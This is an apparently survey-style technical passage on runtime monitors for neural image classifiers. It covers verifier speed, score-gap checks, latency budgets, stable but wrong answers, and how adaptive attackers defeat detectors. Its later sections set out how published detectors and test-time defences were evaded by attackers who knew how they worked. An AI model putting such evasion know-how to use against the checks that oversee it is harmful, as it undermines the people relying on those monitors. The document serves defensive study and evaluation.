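A formal verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a region. Most current verifiers calculate bounds on the values in each layer and use them to calculate bounds for the next layer.

For example, a small network takes two inputs, a and b, and computes two hidden numbers, a + b and a − b. A ReLU then replaces any negative hidden number with zero. The score is the first resulting number minus the second, minus 0.5, and the network labels the input "positive" if the score is above zero. At the input (2, 1), the hidden numbers are 3 and 1, so the score is 1.5.

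Suppose the radius is 0.5 in the maximum norm. Then a lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and b between 0.5 and 1.5. The first hidden number must be between 2 and 4, and the second between 0 and 2. The lowest score these ranges allow is 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5, so they don't prove that the answer is stable.

The ranges are too pessimistic because the hidden numbers are not independent. They can't both equal 2 at once, since the first does so only when a is 1.5 and the second only when a is 2.5. Linear bound propagation avoids this problem by writing each hidden number as a formula in the original inputs. Neither hidden number can be negative here, so the ReLUs change nothing and the score is (a + b) − (a − b) − 0.5 = 2b − 0.5. Its lowest value is 0.5, which proves that the answer stays "positive".

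If a hidden number could be positive or negative, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines, which loses some precision. When the bound is too weak, the verifier can split the problem into one case where the number is positive and one where it is negative, and bound each separately. Repeating this, which is called branch and bound, gives tighter bounds, but each split can double the number of cases.

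### What size of network verifiers can handle

The annual competition for these programs is a good guide to their current speed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 3,373 tasks in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), with proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, solved 3,108.

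Many of the tasks have generous time limits. The CIFAR-100 tasks use networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and allow about 100 seconds per image. The largest network, VGG16, has 138 million parameters and classifies full-sized photographs, and its tasks have an average limit of 20 minutes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* explains that some VGG16 tasks let only a single pixel change. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The image transformers in the competition have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers.

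Competition tasks tend to be harder than typical inputs because the people who propose them often remove the easy ones. A test of α,β-CROWN on six image networks is a better guide to ordinary inputs. It used 10,000 test images per network, allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image, and left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases (5%) unsolved. Developers had trained these seven-layer convolutional networks specifically to be easy to certify. The unsolved share was 6.6% for one network and 14.3% for a wider version of it.

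Such training greatly reduces accuracy at larger radii. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the better of the two networks classified 57.2% of unaltered photographs correctly and had certificates for 35.5%. RobustBench's leading model classifies about twice that second share correctly under attack, but without certificates.

A runtime monitor might use a simpler verifier that tries an attack, calculates bounds without branching, and gives up if neither works. Konstantin Kaulen entered such a program, SuperSimple, as a baseline. It solved 46% of the main-track tasks (1,551), but only 544 of those solutions were proofs, and the rest were counterexamples.

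The verifiers took between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds to start. A monitor could avoid most of this delay by keeping the verifier loaded. Verifiers can also return wrong results, so their certificates are not completely reliable. The competition recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one for the winner.

### Margin consistency: ranking answers by their score gap

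The gap between the two highest scores may be useful even without a good Lipschitz constant. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) calls a model margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the one with the smaller score gap is also closer to the decision boundary. If a model has this property, the monitor can use the score gap to find fragile answers without running an attack.

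Ngnawé and colleagues prove that every radius has a threshold on the gap that separates the fragile inputs from the stable ones if and only if this ordering holds for every pair of inputs. For example, suppose the ordering fails for two inputs, one with a boundary distance of 0.02 and a gap of 0.4, and the other with a distance of 0.05 and a gap of 0.3. At a radius of 0.03, only the first input is fragile, but any gap threshold that flags it also flags the second.

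A Lipschitz constant doesn't ensure this ordering. It guarantees that the gap is at most L times the distance, and both inputs in this example satisfy that bound if L is 20. Margin consistency ranks the inputs but doesn't give a distance for any of them.

They tested 32 models trained against attacks, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. They estimated the true distances with an attack that searches for the smallest successful change. They measured agreement between the two orderings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order. A τ of 0.75, for example, means that 87.5% of pairs are in the same order.

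The table shows how well the gap identified inputs that were fragile at a radius of 8/255. The last column gives the share of stable inputs that a monitor would flag if its threshold were set to catch 95% of the fragile ones.

| Models | Kendall's τ | AUC | Stable inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of the 19 CIFAR-10 models | 0.68–0.82 | 0.93–0.98 | 13–33% |
| All 13 CIFAR-100 models | 0.74–0.85 | 0.94–0.98 | 12–30% |
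| CIFAR-10 exception DI0 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 exception XU80 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |

Suppose 400 of every 1,000 inputs are fragile, and the threshold flags 95% of them and 15% of the stable ones. The monitor then flags 380 fragile and 90 stable inputs. It accepts the answers for the other 530 inputs, of which 20, or about 4%, are fragile. This is a good result for a check that adds almost no time to the original model call.

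A high robust accuracy doesn't guarantee margin consistency. XU80, one of the two exceptions, was among the most robust CIFAR-10 models in the study, with a robust accuracy of 63.9%. Both exceptions were trained with methods designed to increase the boundary distance directly, but the study doesn't establish whether this caused the failure.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the property holds when the network's internal representation scales all distances near the input by the same factor. If it stretches some regions more than others, the same score gap can correspond to different distances. They also warn that very long training may weaken the property by giving all images of a class similar representations at the last layer.

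For the two exceptions, they trained a small extra network to predict the boundary distance from the model's internal representation, using attack results on 5,000 training images. This raised τ to 0.57 for DI0 and 0.62 for XU80. The share of stable inputs flagged fell to 51% for DI0 and 33% for XU80, so DI0 would still be hard to monitor this way.

The method gives no certificate, and developers have to test each model before relying on it. It is also of little use at this radius for a network that wasn't trained against attacks, because almost all of that network's answers are fragile. The study covered normal test images and left for later research inputs from other sources and inputs crafted to mislead the score gap.

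### A budget of 33 milliseconds

At 30 frames a second, the system has 33 milliseconds to answer each image and check the answer. In Cohen and colleagues' test with 100 noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph, each copy took 1.5 milliseconds. At that speed, the model can process 22 copies in the time available for one frame.

Smoothing could use one of those calls to guess the answer and the other 21 to vote on it. If all 21 agreed with the guess, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence would be 0.29 with σ = 0.5. A single dissenting vote would cut it to 0.18. Smoothing can therefore certify answers at camera speed, but the radii are small and nearly all the votes must agree under heavy noise.

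A monitor that keeps the original answer has 21 calls left for probes, which it could use on 21 blurred or compressed copies of the image. An attack step takes longer because it also runs backwards through the network to find the gradient. Park and colleagues count a backward pass as two ordinary calls, so a step takes about three calls and seven steps would fit. That estimate is optimistic because the 1.5 milliseconds comes from processing many copies together, while attack steps must run one after another. Zhao and colleagues measured 18 milliseconds per step on ImageNet, and at that speed only one step fits.

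Preparing part of the attack in advance can save time. In *ROOM*, Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues (2022) studied how fast an attacker could alter live audio or video. Their method first computes adversarial changes for many images, all meant to make the model mistake one class for another, and stores the change that correlates best with the rest. When a new image arrives, the attack starts from the stored change and refines it until time runs out. This made the iterated attack up to 12 times faster.

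ROOM processed 1,250 frames a second on MNIST with a success rate of 100%, and 200 on CIFAR-10 with a success rate above 60%. On ImageNet, it processed only 16 frames a second, with a success rate of 60%. A monitor using ROOM would have time to spare on the small MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, but would need 62.5 milliseconds for each ImageNet photograph.

The attack's success rate matters as much as its speed, because the monitor accepts the answer whenever the attack fails. However, ROOM's attacks aim for a chosen wrong class, while a monitor only needs to reach any other class, which is easier.

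The table compares published times with the interval between frames. The tests used different computers and networks, so only the large differences are meaningful.

| Check | Images | Time per image | Frame intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score gap | any | one ordinary model call | under 1 if the model keeps up |
| ROOM attack | CIFAR-10 | 5 ms | 0.15 |
| ROOM attack | ImageNet | 62.5 ms | 1.9 |
| Smoothed vote, 100 copies, no radius | ImageNet | 150 ms | 4.5 |
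| Smoothing, early stopping | CIFAR-10 | 1.2 s | 36 |
| Smoothing, 100,000 copies | CIFAR-10 | 15 s | 450 |
| Smoothing, 100,000 copies | ImageNet | 110 s | 3,300 |
| Formal verifier, competition limit | CIFAR-100 | up to 100 s | up to 3,000 |

Extra hardware helps some methods more than others. Noisy copies are independent, so in principle 3,300 graphics cards could certify an ImageNet photograph within one frame. Two cards running an attack on alternate frames could handle twice the frame rate of one card, but each answer would still arrive 62.5 milliseconds late.

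### Checking only some inputs

A monitor can save its slowest checks for the answers that seem most doubtful. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest using the score gap to choose inputs for a stronger attack or a formal verifier. Suppose the monitor uses the gap to clear 80% of frames almost instantly, and each of the others needs an attack lasting 150 milliseconds. The average is then about 30 milliseconds per frame, which fits the budget.

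An average can hide long delays, however, because doubtful frames tend to arrive in clusters, for example when a car drives into fog. Ten doubtful frames in a row would arrive within a third of a second but need 1.5 seconds of work, so the last would wait more than a second for its result. The monitor therefore needs a deadline after which it flags any unfinished frame. Answers cleared by the score gap also remain uncertified, and some will be fragile.

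A certificate covers every input within its radius, but for video that radius is usually too small to reuse the certificate for the next frame. If camera noise changed every value in an ImageNet-sized frame by one step out of 255, the Euclidean distance between the two frames would be 1.52. This is more than the radius of 1.16 in the smoothing example, even if nothing in the scene has moved.

Systems with only a few input numbers may not need to certify each answer at run time. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of control problems with two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The verifier has about 90 seconds per task to prove a safety property for every state within set limits. When it succeeds, engineers have the proof before release, and a passive monitor can check that the system stays within those limits.

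Operators can also certify a random sample of accepted answers afterwards. With a limit of 100 seconds per case, a verifier can examine at least 864 answers a day. If it finds adversarial examples for 17 of them, then at least about 2% of the answers the monitor accepts are fragile. The result comes too late to stop those answers, but it helps operators decide whether the monitor needs a stricter threshold or a stronger attack.

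## Does a stable answer mean a correct one?

A stable answer is not necessarily correct. An answer is stable if the model gives it again on nearby inputs, and correct if it matches the facts. An answer can have both properties, only one of them, or neither. Stable answers are more likely to be correct than fragile ones, but a model can repeat a mistake on every nearby input, and small changes to the input can overturn many of its correct answers.

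| Answer | Example | Monitor's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | A network labels a photograph correctly, and mirroring the photograph hardly changes the class probabilities | accept | correct answer |
| Fragile and right | A network labels a photograph correctly, but saving it as a JPEG file changes the label | flag | false alarm |
| Fragile and wrong | A network mislabels a photograph, and mirroring it shifts the probabilities sharply | flag | real alarm |
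| Stable and wrong | A network gives a retinal scan the wrong diagnosis, and gives the same diagnosis to altered copies | accept | missed error |

A monitor can catch only the errors in the third row, so its value depends on how many of the model's errors are fragile.

### Mistakes learned from data

Delseny and colleagues point out that a learned model's behaviour comes mainly from its training data, while an ordinary program's comes from its instructions. If the data misrepresent the task, the model may make the same mistake consistently, and small changes to the input won't expose it. For example, some language models repeat a falsehood each time someone asks the same question.

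Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, found that a network's wrong answers on retinal scans can be stable. Of the training scans, 47.2% were healthy and only 8.0% showed drusen, small deposits under the retina. The test set had equal numbers of scans for each of four diagnoses. One network recognised just 12% of the drusen scans. When Kalita and Singh altered the scans mildly, for example by blurring them or adding faint noise, the wrong answers on drusen scans were as stable as any others. Retraining the whole network raised the share of drusen scans it recognised to 33%.

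They then created the same kind of imbalance on purpose by removing 98% of the training images for two CIFAR-10 classes. The share of test images from those classes that the network classified correctly fell from 77% to 9%. Yet the labels of these images stayed the same under 82% of the mild changes, compared with 87% before, so a monitor that counted changed labels would have detected very little of the drop in accuracy.

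Correcting for the imbalance, without any probes, raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53% across all the networks. The correction multiplies each class's probability by its share of the test data divided by its share of the training data. Suppose a network gives a scan an 80% probability of being healthy and 20% of showing drusen. The healthy figure becomes 0.8 × 0.25/0.472 = 0.42 and the drusen figure 0.2 × 0.25/0.080 = 0.63, so the diagnosis changes to drusen.

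The backdoors described earlier also produce stable errors. Zhao and colleagues estimated that, in a digit classifier with a backdoor, images carrying the trigger pattern were about twice as far from the decision boundary as ordinary digits.

### Inputs far from anything familiar

The distance to the decision boundary doesn't show whether an input resembles the training data. The classifier in the opening example computes the score 3a + 4b − 5. Suppose its training points all had coordinates between 0 and 5. The point (300, 100) is far from all of them, but its score is 1,295 and its distance to the boundary is 259. An adversarial monitor would rate this answer far more stable than the answer for any training point.

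Deep networks are less extreme, but stability is still a poor test of familiarity. Kalita and Singh gave CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. They tried to detect these photographs by counting how many of six mild changes did not alter the predicted label, which gave an AUC of 0.684. The model's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class, did much better, with an AUC of 0.890.

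### When the true answer changes and the model's does not

A model can keep giving the same answer when the input has changed enough to make that answer wrong. This is the reverse of an adversarial example, which changes the model's answer but not the correct one. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing the network's internal activity. They partly blame the usual training loss, which doesn't prevent a network from ignoring features that matter to the task.

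A monitor that looks for changed answers can't detect this failure, because the answer stays the same when it should change. Training a model against attacks can make the problem worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to be robust to input changes within a radius were more vulnerable to this failure than classifiers without that training, even for changes inside that radius.

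*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a trade-off between the two kinds of failure. For example, suppose painting ten black pixels white turns a handwritten 3 into an 8. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the Euclidean size of this change is √10, or about 3.2. Lightening all 784 pixels by 0.12 is a slightly larger change, at about 3.4, but leaves the digit a 3. A model that is locally robust at a radius of 3.4 keeps its answer under both changes, so it must misread either the original 3 or the new 8.

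### Correct answers that are fragile

Saving CIFAR-10 images as JPEG files changed 21.7% of the labels from the four networks that Kalita and Singh tested. Those networks were wrong on only about 14% of the images before compression, so even if compression changed every wrong label, it must also have changed correct labels on about 8% of the images. The RobustBench scores show that a deliberate attack changes far more.

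The choice of radius determines which answers count as fragile. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) measured how far an attack had to move each image, in the maximum norm, to change a network's label. For an ordinary network, the median distance was 0.00017 for wrong answers and 0.00089 for right ones. For a network trained against attacks, the medians were 0.00049 and 0.0033. The table shows whether the median answer in each group is stable at four radii.

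| Radius | Ordinary network, wrong | Ordinary network, right | Attack-trained network, wrong | Attack-trained network, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | stable | stable | stable | stable |
| 0.0003 | fragile | stable | stable | stable |
| 0.001 | fragile | fragile | fragile | stable |
| 0.005 | fragile | fragile | fragile | fragile |

A radius of 0.0003 suits the ordinary network because the monitor would flag more than half of the wrong answers and fewer than half of the right ones. If developers kept that radius after training the network against attacks, the monitor would accept more than half of the wrong answers. They therefore need to choose the radius again after each retraining.

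Training against attacks moved both groups away from the boundary, so it didn't make errors easier to detect in this experiment. The AUC was 0.829 before and 0.825 after. In a second experiment, with a larger network on CIFAR-10, the AUC rose from 0.926 to 0.955.

### Comparison with the model's own confidence

A monitor that uses extra runs of the model should detect errors better than the model's own confidence, which needs no extra runs. Some studies of fragility don't make this comparison. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) sorted test images into ten equal groups by the size of the change an attack needed to succeed. Accuracy rose from the most fragile group to the most stable, so fragility is related to errors. But confidence rose as well, and the experiment doesn't show whether fragility or confidence better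 predicts errors.

Qin and colleagues found that confidence was too high in every group and generally most inflated for fragile images, except on ImageNet, where confidence was fairly accurate for the most fragile group. A monitor could use this result to lower the stated confidence of fragile answers.

The next table compares several checks directly with confidence. Here the AUC measures how well each check separates wrong answers from right ones.

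| Check | Images | AUC of the check | AUC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six mild changes, networks with only the last layer retrained | four image sets | 0.819 | 0.876 |
| Six mild changes, fully trained networks | CIFAR-10 | 0.904 | 0.920 |
| Mirroring, blurring and similar changes | ImageNet | 0.852 | 0.842 |
| Attack distance | CIFAR-10 | 0.959 | 0.937 |
| Attack distance | CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 |
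| Attack distance | ImageNet | 0.847 | 0.868 |

The first two rows come from Kalita and Singh. Their score combines the share of altered copies that keep the label with how much the confidence changes. It needs seven runs of the model per image, which made it 8 to 15 times slower than reading the confidence. It was also the worse detector of the two for every type of network they tested.

The third row is from Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*. They compared the class probabilities for each image with those for its altered copies. This detected errors slightly better than confidence did on ImageNet, but confidence did better on networks trained to resist attacks, scoring 0.842 against 0.825 on CIFAR-100. They also trained a small network to predict errors from the scores of the original and altered images,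 which raised the ImageNet AUC to 0.875. That network learned from labelled errors, and the comparison includes no detector trained on the original scores alone, so the altered copies may account for only part of the gain.

The last three rows are from Yan and Weng, who used networks trained to suit their method. The training moves correctly classified images away from the decision boundary and misclassified ones towards it. Even so, attack distance beat confidence only on CIFAR-10.

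Zhao and colleagues' extension of their attack-effort detector covers adversarial, backdoored and mislabelled images, but explicitly excludes ordinary classification errors and unfamiliar inputs. It therefore doesn't help to settle whether a stable answer is correct.

### A fast estimate of attack distance

An attack-based check doesn't have to be slow. Yan and Weng's fastest method calculates one gradient, moves the image slightly in the direction the gradient gives, and measures how quickly each rival class catches up with the predicted one. It then estimates the distance as

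distance ≈ gap between the two scores ÷ rate at which the gap closes,

and keeps the smallest result over all the rivals. For a linear classifier like the one in the opening example, this gives the exact distance in the maximum norm. For a deep network, the result is only an approximation.

On CIFAR-10, this method processed 825 images a second with an AUC of 0.957. A standard attack that searches for the nearest boundary processed 18 a second, and its AUC was only slightly higher, at 0.963. The confidence-based method processed 952 a second, but Yan and Weng's version first computes a gradient to adjust the image, so plain confidence would be faster. For detecting ordinary errors, then, a rough estimate of the distance to the boundary works nearly as well as a careful one.

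### Why mild changes add so little

Kalita and Singh explain their result with the gap between the two highest scores. Suppose a network gives "cat" a score of 5 and "dog" a score of 3. A slight blur lowers the first by 0.8 and raises the second by 0.9. The two movements add up to 1.7, which is less than the gap of 2, so the label stays "cat". In general, a change can alter the label only if

gap ≤ movement of the winning score + largest movement of any rival's score.

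The gap is available before the monitor generates any probes. Probes show how far the scores move, but this helps detect errors only if the scores move further for wrong answers than for right answers with the same gap. To test this, Kalita and Singh sorted images into ten groups by gap and compared wrong and right answers within each group. The amount of movement separated them with an AUC of 0.515, hardly better than guessing.

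Mild changes to the input were no better at detecting the most dangerous errors, those the model makes with high confidence. Among answers with at least 90% confidence, the share of altered copies that kept the label had an AUC of 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the score gap. Attack distance may be more useful for these errors. Yan and Weng found that it lost less of its accuracy than other measures when only high-confidence answers were considered.

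Developers can use the same inequality to certify answers against mild changes without generating probes at run time. They apply the six changes to 1,000 unlabelled images and record an upper limit on how much any of the changes could have narrowed each image's score gap. They set a threshold that about 95% of these limits don't exceed, and the monitor certifies an answer if its score gap is above that threshold. If new images resemble the first 1,000, there is at most a 5% chance that the monitor certifies an image's answer and one of the changes still alters its label. In the tests, this happened for about 0.02% of images.

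Certified answers were correct 98.9% of the time, so even these very stable answers were sometimes wrong. Uncertified answers were still correct 82.6% of the time. The method certified 23.2% of images on average, but only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for one group of networks.

### Where probes do help

When a network is overconfident, probes can detect errors that its confidence does not reveal. Kalita and Singh tested this with noisy CIFAR-10 photographs, on which the networks' average confidence was 38 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Blurring a photograph removes some of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. A score based on blurring alone had an AUC of 0.878 on these images, compared with 0.753 for the score gap.

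This advantage is hard to use in practice. Kalita and Singh trained a detector to combine the probe results with confidence. Under noise, it clearly outperformed confidence alone only when its training data included labelled noisy images. A detector trained on other problems, such as blur and bad weather, gained just 0.002.

Another option is to average the model's probabilities over the altered copies instead of looking for disagreement. With mirrored and slightly shifted copies, the averaged confidence reached an AUC of 0.939 on fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 0.920 for ordinary confidence. On a second set of networks, both scored 0.865. A system that already makes extra runs could try averaging before counting changed labels.

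### Repeating published results

Published detection rates may also be hard to reproduce. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) tested three monitors that inspect a network or its internal activity without altering the input. They reproduced the published results of one of them, SelfChecker, the layer-by-layer check described earlier, on a CIFAR-10 network that got 1,955 of 10,000 answers wrong. SelfChecker caught 1,251 of those errors and wrongly flagged 239 correct answers.

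The second monitor, Prophecy, learns rules from examples of right and wrong answers. It caught only 4.9% of the errors on CIFAR-10, probably because the network made few mistakes on its training images. With balanced examples, Prophecy caught 74%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 2.3% to 17.9%.

The study ranked the third monitor, DeepInfer, best on average, but this ranking looks unreliable. For all 30 models, the number of correct decisions credited to DeepInfer equals the number of correct answers the model gave. For one model on CIFAR-10, for example, both numbers are 8,045. The figures therefore probably describe the models' accuracy instead of DeepInfer's. The study also doesn't measure confidence as a baseline, so it can't show whether any of the three monitors is worth using.

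### What an alarm is worth

SelfChecker's alarms in that test were right 84% of the time, largely because the network was wrong so often. If a network made only 200 errors in 10,000 answers and SelfChecker kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would catch 128 errors and flag 291 correct answers, so only 31% of its alarms would be right.

A second example shows the effect on the answers the monitor doesn't flag. A model gives 10,000 answers, 200 of them wrong. Its monitor flags 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones.

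| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 490 | 610 |
| Accepted | 80 | 9,310 | 9,390 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 120 of the 610 alarms, or about 20%, catch real errors. The error rate among accepted answers falls from 2% to 80/9,390, or about 0.85%, but the monitor withholds about four right answers for every error it catches. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A doctor might willingly review 610 scans to find 120 mistakes, but a car that braked 610 times for 120 real errors could cause accidents.

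### Why the rates need labelled data from operation

Operators can count alarms, but the count doesn't show how many errors the monitor catches. The 610 alarms in the example could also come from a monitor that catches 10% of the errors (20) and flags 6% of the right answers (590). That monitor would be almost useless, because it would leave 180 errors among the accepted answers, an error rate of 1.9%. To tell the two monitors apart, someone has to find the right answers for a sample of real inputs.

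Operators have to check accepted answers as well as flagged ones, because the errors the monitor missed are among the accepted answers. In the first example, a random sample of 1,000 accepted answers would contain about nine errors. Finding nine is consistent with a true error rate from about 0.4% to 1.7%, so operators would need a larger sample for a precise figure.

Rates estimated from labels collected before release may be wrong later, since the inputs can change. On CIFAR-10 images that Kalita and Singh had corrupted, the AUC of their stability score fell from 0.802 to 0.737, and the AUC of confidence fell from 0.883 to 0.815. The share of errors that are stable can change too. If a new kind of input produces mostly stable errors, the monitor catches a smaller share of all errors, and the number of alarms may hardly change.

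The labels can be wrong. Zhao and colleagues examined MNIST digits that people had mislabelled and found that the network's answers for them were about as far from the decision boundary as its answers for ordinary digits. A stable answer that looks wrong on such an image may be correct, so reviewers should check these cases before counting them against the monitor.

### From error rates to failures per hour

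Safety engineers aim to limit the most dangerous failures of a large aircraft's systems to about one in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). The detection rates in the example are too low to support a claim of meeting that target. If the model gave one answer a second, it would make 72 errors an hour, and the monitor would miss about 29 of them. Most errors are harmless, but even if only one in a million of the missed errors led to a catastrophe, the catastrophe rate would be about 29,000 times the target.

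Testing can't close a gap of that size either. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years for a single system. A 60% detection rate measured on a few hundred errors gives very little information about the rare combinations of circumstances that cause accidents.

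Adding a second monitor, like adding components that vote, helps only if they don't all fail on the same inputs. If the second monitor caught 60% of the 80 errors that the first one missed, 32 would remain. But if both check for changed answers, both will miss stable errors, and most of the 80 may remain.

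## Does the check still work against an attacker who knows about it?

A check usually doesn't work against an attacker who knows about it, or works much less well. Most published detection rates come from tests in which the attacker didn't know about the monitor. When researchers have repeated such tests with an attacker who did, most of the protection has disappeared. An exact monitor is an exception, because the Counter-Attack guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, but exact attacks are too slow for most systems.

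### Accidents, unaware attackers and adaptive attackers

Accidental faults, such as dirt on a lens or a worn road sign, involve no attacker. An unaware attacker tries to fool the model but does not account for the monitor. An adaptive attacker knows how the monitor works and designs inputs with it in mind.

A detection rate means less against an adaptive attacker, because it is an average over many inputs and the attacker needs only one. A monitor might miss only 1% of accidental faults, but an attacker who finds an input in that 1% can send it repeatedly. If the monitor always makes the same probes, it will miss that input every time.

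In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but doesn't have its parameters. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters as well. For a commercial product that uses a published method, the limited-knowledge attacker may be the most realistic.

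### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, and an attacker with perfect knowledge evaded all of them. They measured each detector's benefit by how much more it forced the attacker to change the image. Five detectors gave no benefit, three gave a slight one, and two helped only on simple images. Against a strong attack that ignored the detector, six of the ten were also much less effective than their inventors believed.

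The table shows four of the detectors on MNIST. Without a detector, the average Euclidean size of the attacker's change was 2.05.

| Detector | Attacks stopped, unaware attacker | Average change, perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | 98.5% | 2.26 |
| Separate network trained to spot them | 98% | 2.31 |
| Disagreement among randomised versions of the network | 75% | 3.68 |
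| Blurring the image before classifying it | 80% | no increase |

The detectors in the first two rows caught nearly every attack by someone unaware of them, but an attacker who knew about them succeeded every time with a change only about 10% larger. The dustbin class of Abbasi and colleagues resembles the first detector, though it learns from other kinds of examples and was not among the ten.

The third detector is the closest to an adversarial runtime monitor. It runs 30 randomly altered versions of the network on the same input and flags the input if their answers vary too much. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of attacks by an attacker who didn't know about it, but an adaptive attack evaded it 98% of the time. The adaptive attack's changes to the image had to be about five times as large as without the detector, but they were still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only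 one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

Their first adaptive attack failed against the detector, which still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. If they had stopped there, the detector would have looked fairly secure. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a monitor is secure, especially when the monitor's builders also designed the attack.

Keeping the parameters secret didn't help much either. On MNIST, a limited-knowledge attacker evaded the same detector 90% of the time, or 98% when the changes were 15% larger.

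However, Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the detectors because the inventors had not released their code, and the rebuilt versions may differ from the originals in some details.

### Later tests of defences that claimed to be ready

After 2017, more researchers tested their defences against adaptive attacks before publishing. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences. Their inventors had tried to test them this way, but all 13 failed. This shows that a paper's own adaptive test can be far too weak. It doesn't show that every defence of the period would fail, because these 13 were chosen as good teaching examples.

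One of the 13 was the detector by Yu and colleagues, which combines sensitivity to noise with the number of steps an attack needs. On CIFAR-10, the new attack reduced the model's accuracy to 0% without the detector flagging any of the altered images. Yu and colleagues had advised against using the detector on CIFAR-10, so this result is weaker evidence about the ImageNet version. In their own hardest adaptive tests, that version caught only about half of the altered images.

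### Defences that adjust themselves to each input

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defences that, like monitors, try to gain security by doing extra computation on each input while the model runs. These defences change the input or the model and then return an answer, whereas a monitor flags the input.

The next table gives robust accuracy for six of them on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The last column shows how the underlying model did without the defence.

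| What the defence does | Running time | Reported | Re-tested | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks each input, then classifies the result | 46 times | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Alters the input to make a detector less suspicious | 40 times | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Alters the input to restore natural image structure | 407 times | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Raises the model's confidence in its first answer | 8 times | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
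| Alters the input until transformed copies get similar answers | 518 times | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 176 times | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

All nine papers overestimated their results. Four of the defences, including the first three in the table, left the model less robust than it was alone. Three of those four losses were two percentage points or less, so it is safer to conclude that those defences didn't help than that they did harm. The last defence in the table raised robust accuracy from 0% to 33.7%, but RobustBench's current leader scores 73.71% without any extra calculation at run time.

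The defence in the first row is the most relevant to monitoring. It attacks every input, on the premise that wrong answers change more easily than right ones. The step-counting detectors rely on the same premise. On two other models, the defence made almost no difference. Robust accuracy was 59.2% with and without it on one, and 45.2% against 45.0% on the other. The experiment shows that an adaptive attacker can remove the advantage this premise seems to offer, but it doesn't show how well a monitor that flags inputs would have done.

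Standard tests are harder to apply to defences that run an optimisation on each input. Croce and colleagues note that RobustBench doesn't accept such models, so there is no comparable public ranking. They also found that the most effective attack differed between defences.

### A favourable result without an independent repeat

Zhao and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on their own step-counting detector. They report that combining the detector with training against attacks cut the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 72% to 0%. They later argue that an attacker can't easily include the step count in the search for an adversarial example, and that using several different attacks as detectors makes evasion even harder.

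No independent team appears to have repeated these tests. The closest independent evidence comes from re-tests of Yu and colleagues' detector and of the defence that attacks each input. Both re-tests went badly for the methods tested, but neither used the same design.

There is also reason to be cautious about the argument that the step count is hard to optimise. The inventors of another of the nine defences argued that an adaptive attack on it was infeasible, and reported 50% robust accuracy at a radius of 2/255. Croce and colleagues carried out such an attack and measured 5.6%. Zhao and colleagues showed in their own experiments that an attacker can raise the step count by changing one setting of the Carlini–Wagner attack.

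A convincing repeat would use attacks designed by people with no stake in the detector, and those attacks should pass both of Zimmermann and colleagues' tests for detectors.

### Evaluations from 2024 to 2026

A standard set of attacks can miss much of a defence's weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) tested a defence on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack, a standard set, succeeded 52% of the time, while an attack adapted to the defence using existing techniques succeeded more than 85% of the time.

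Some detector papers now include adaptive attacks in their main evaluation. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, uses attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector together.

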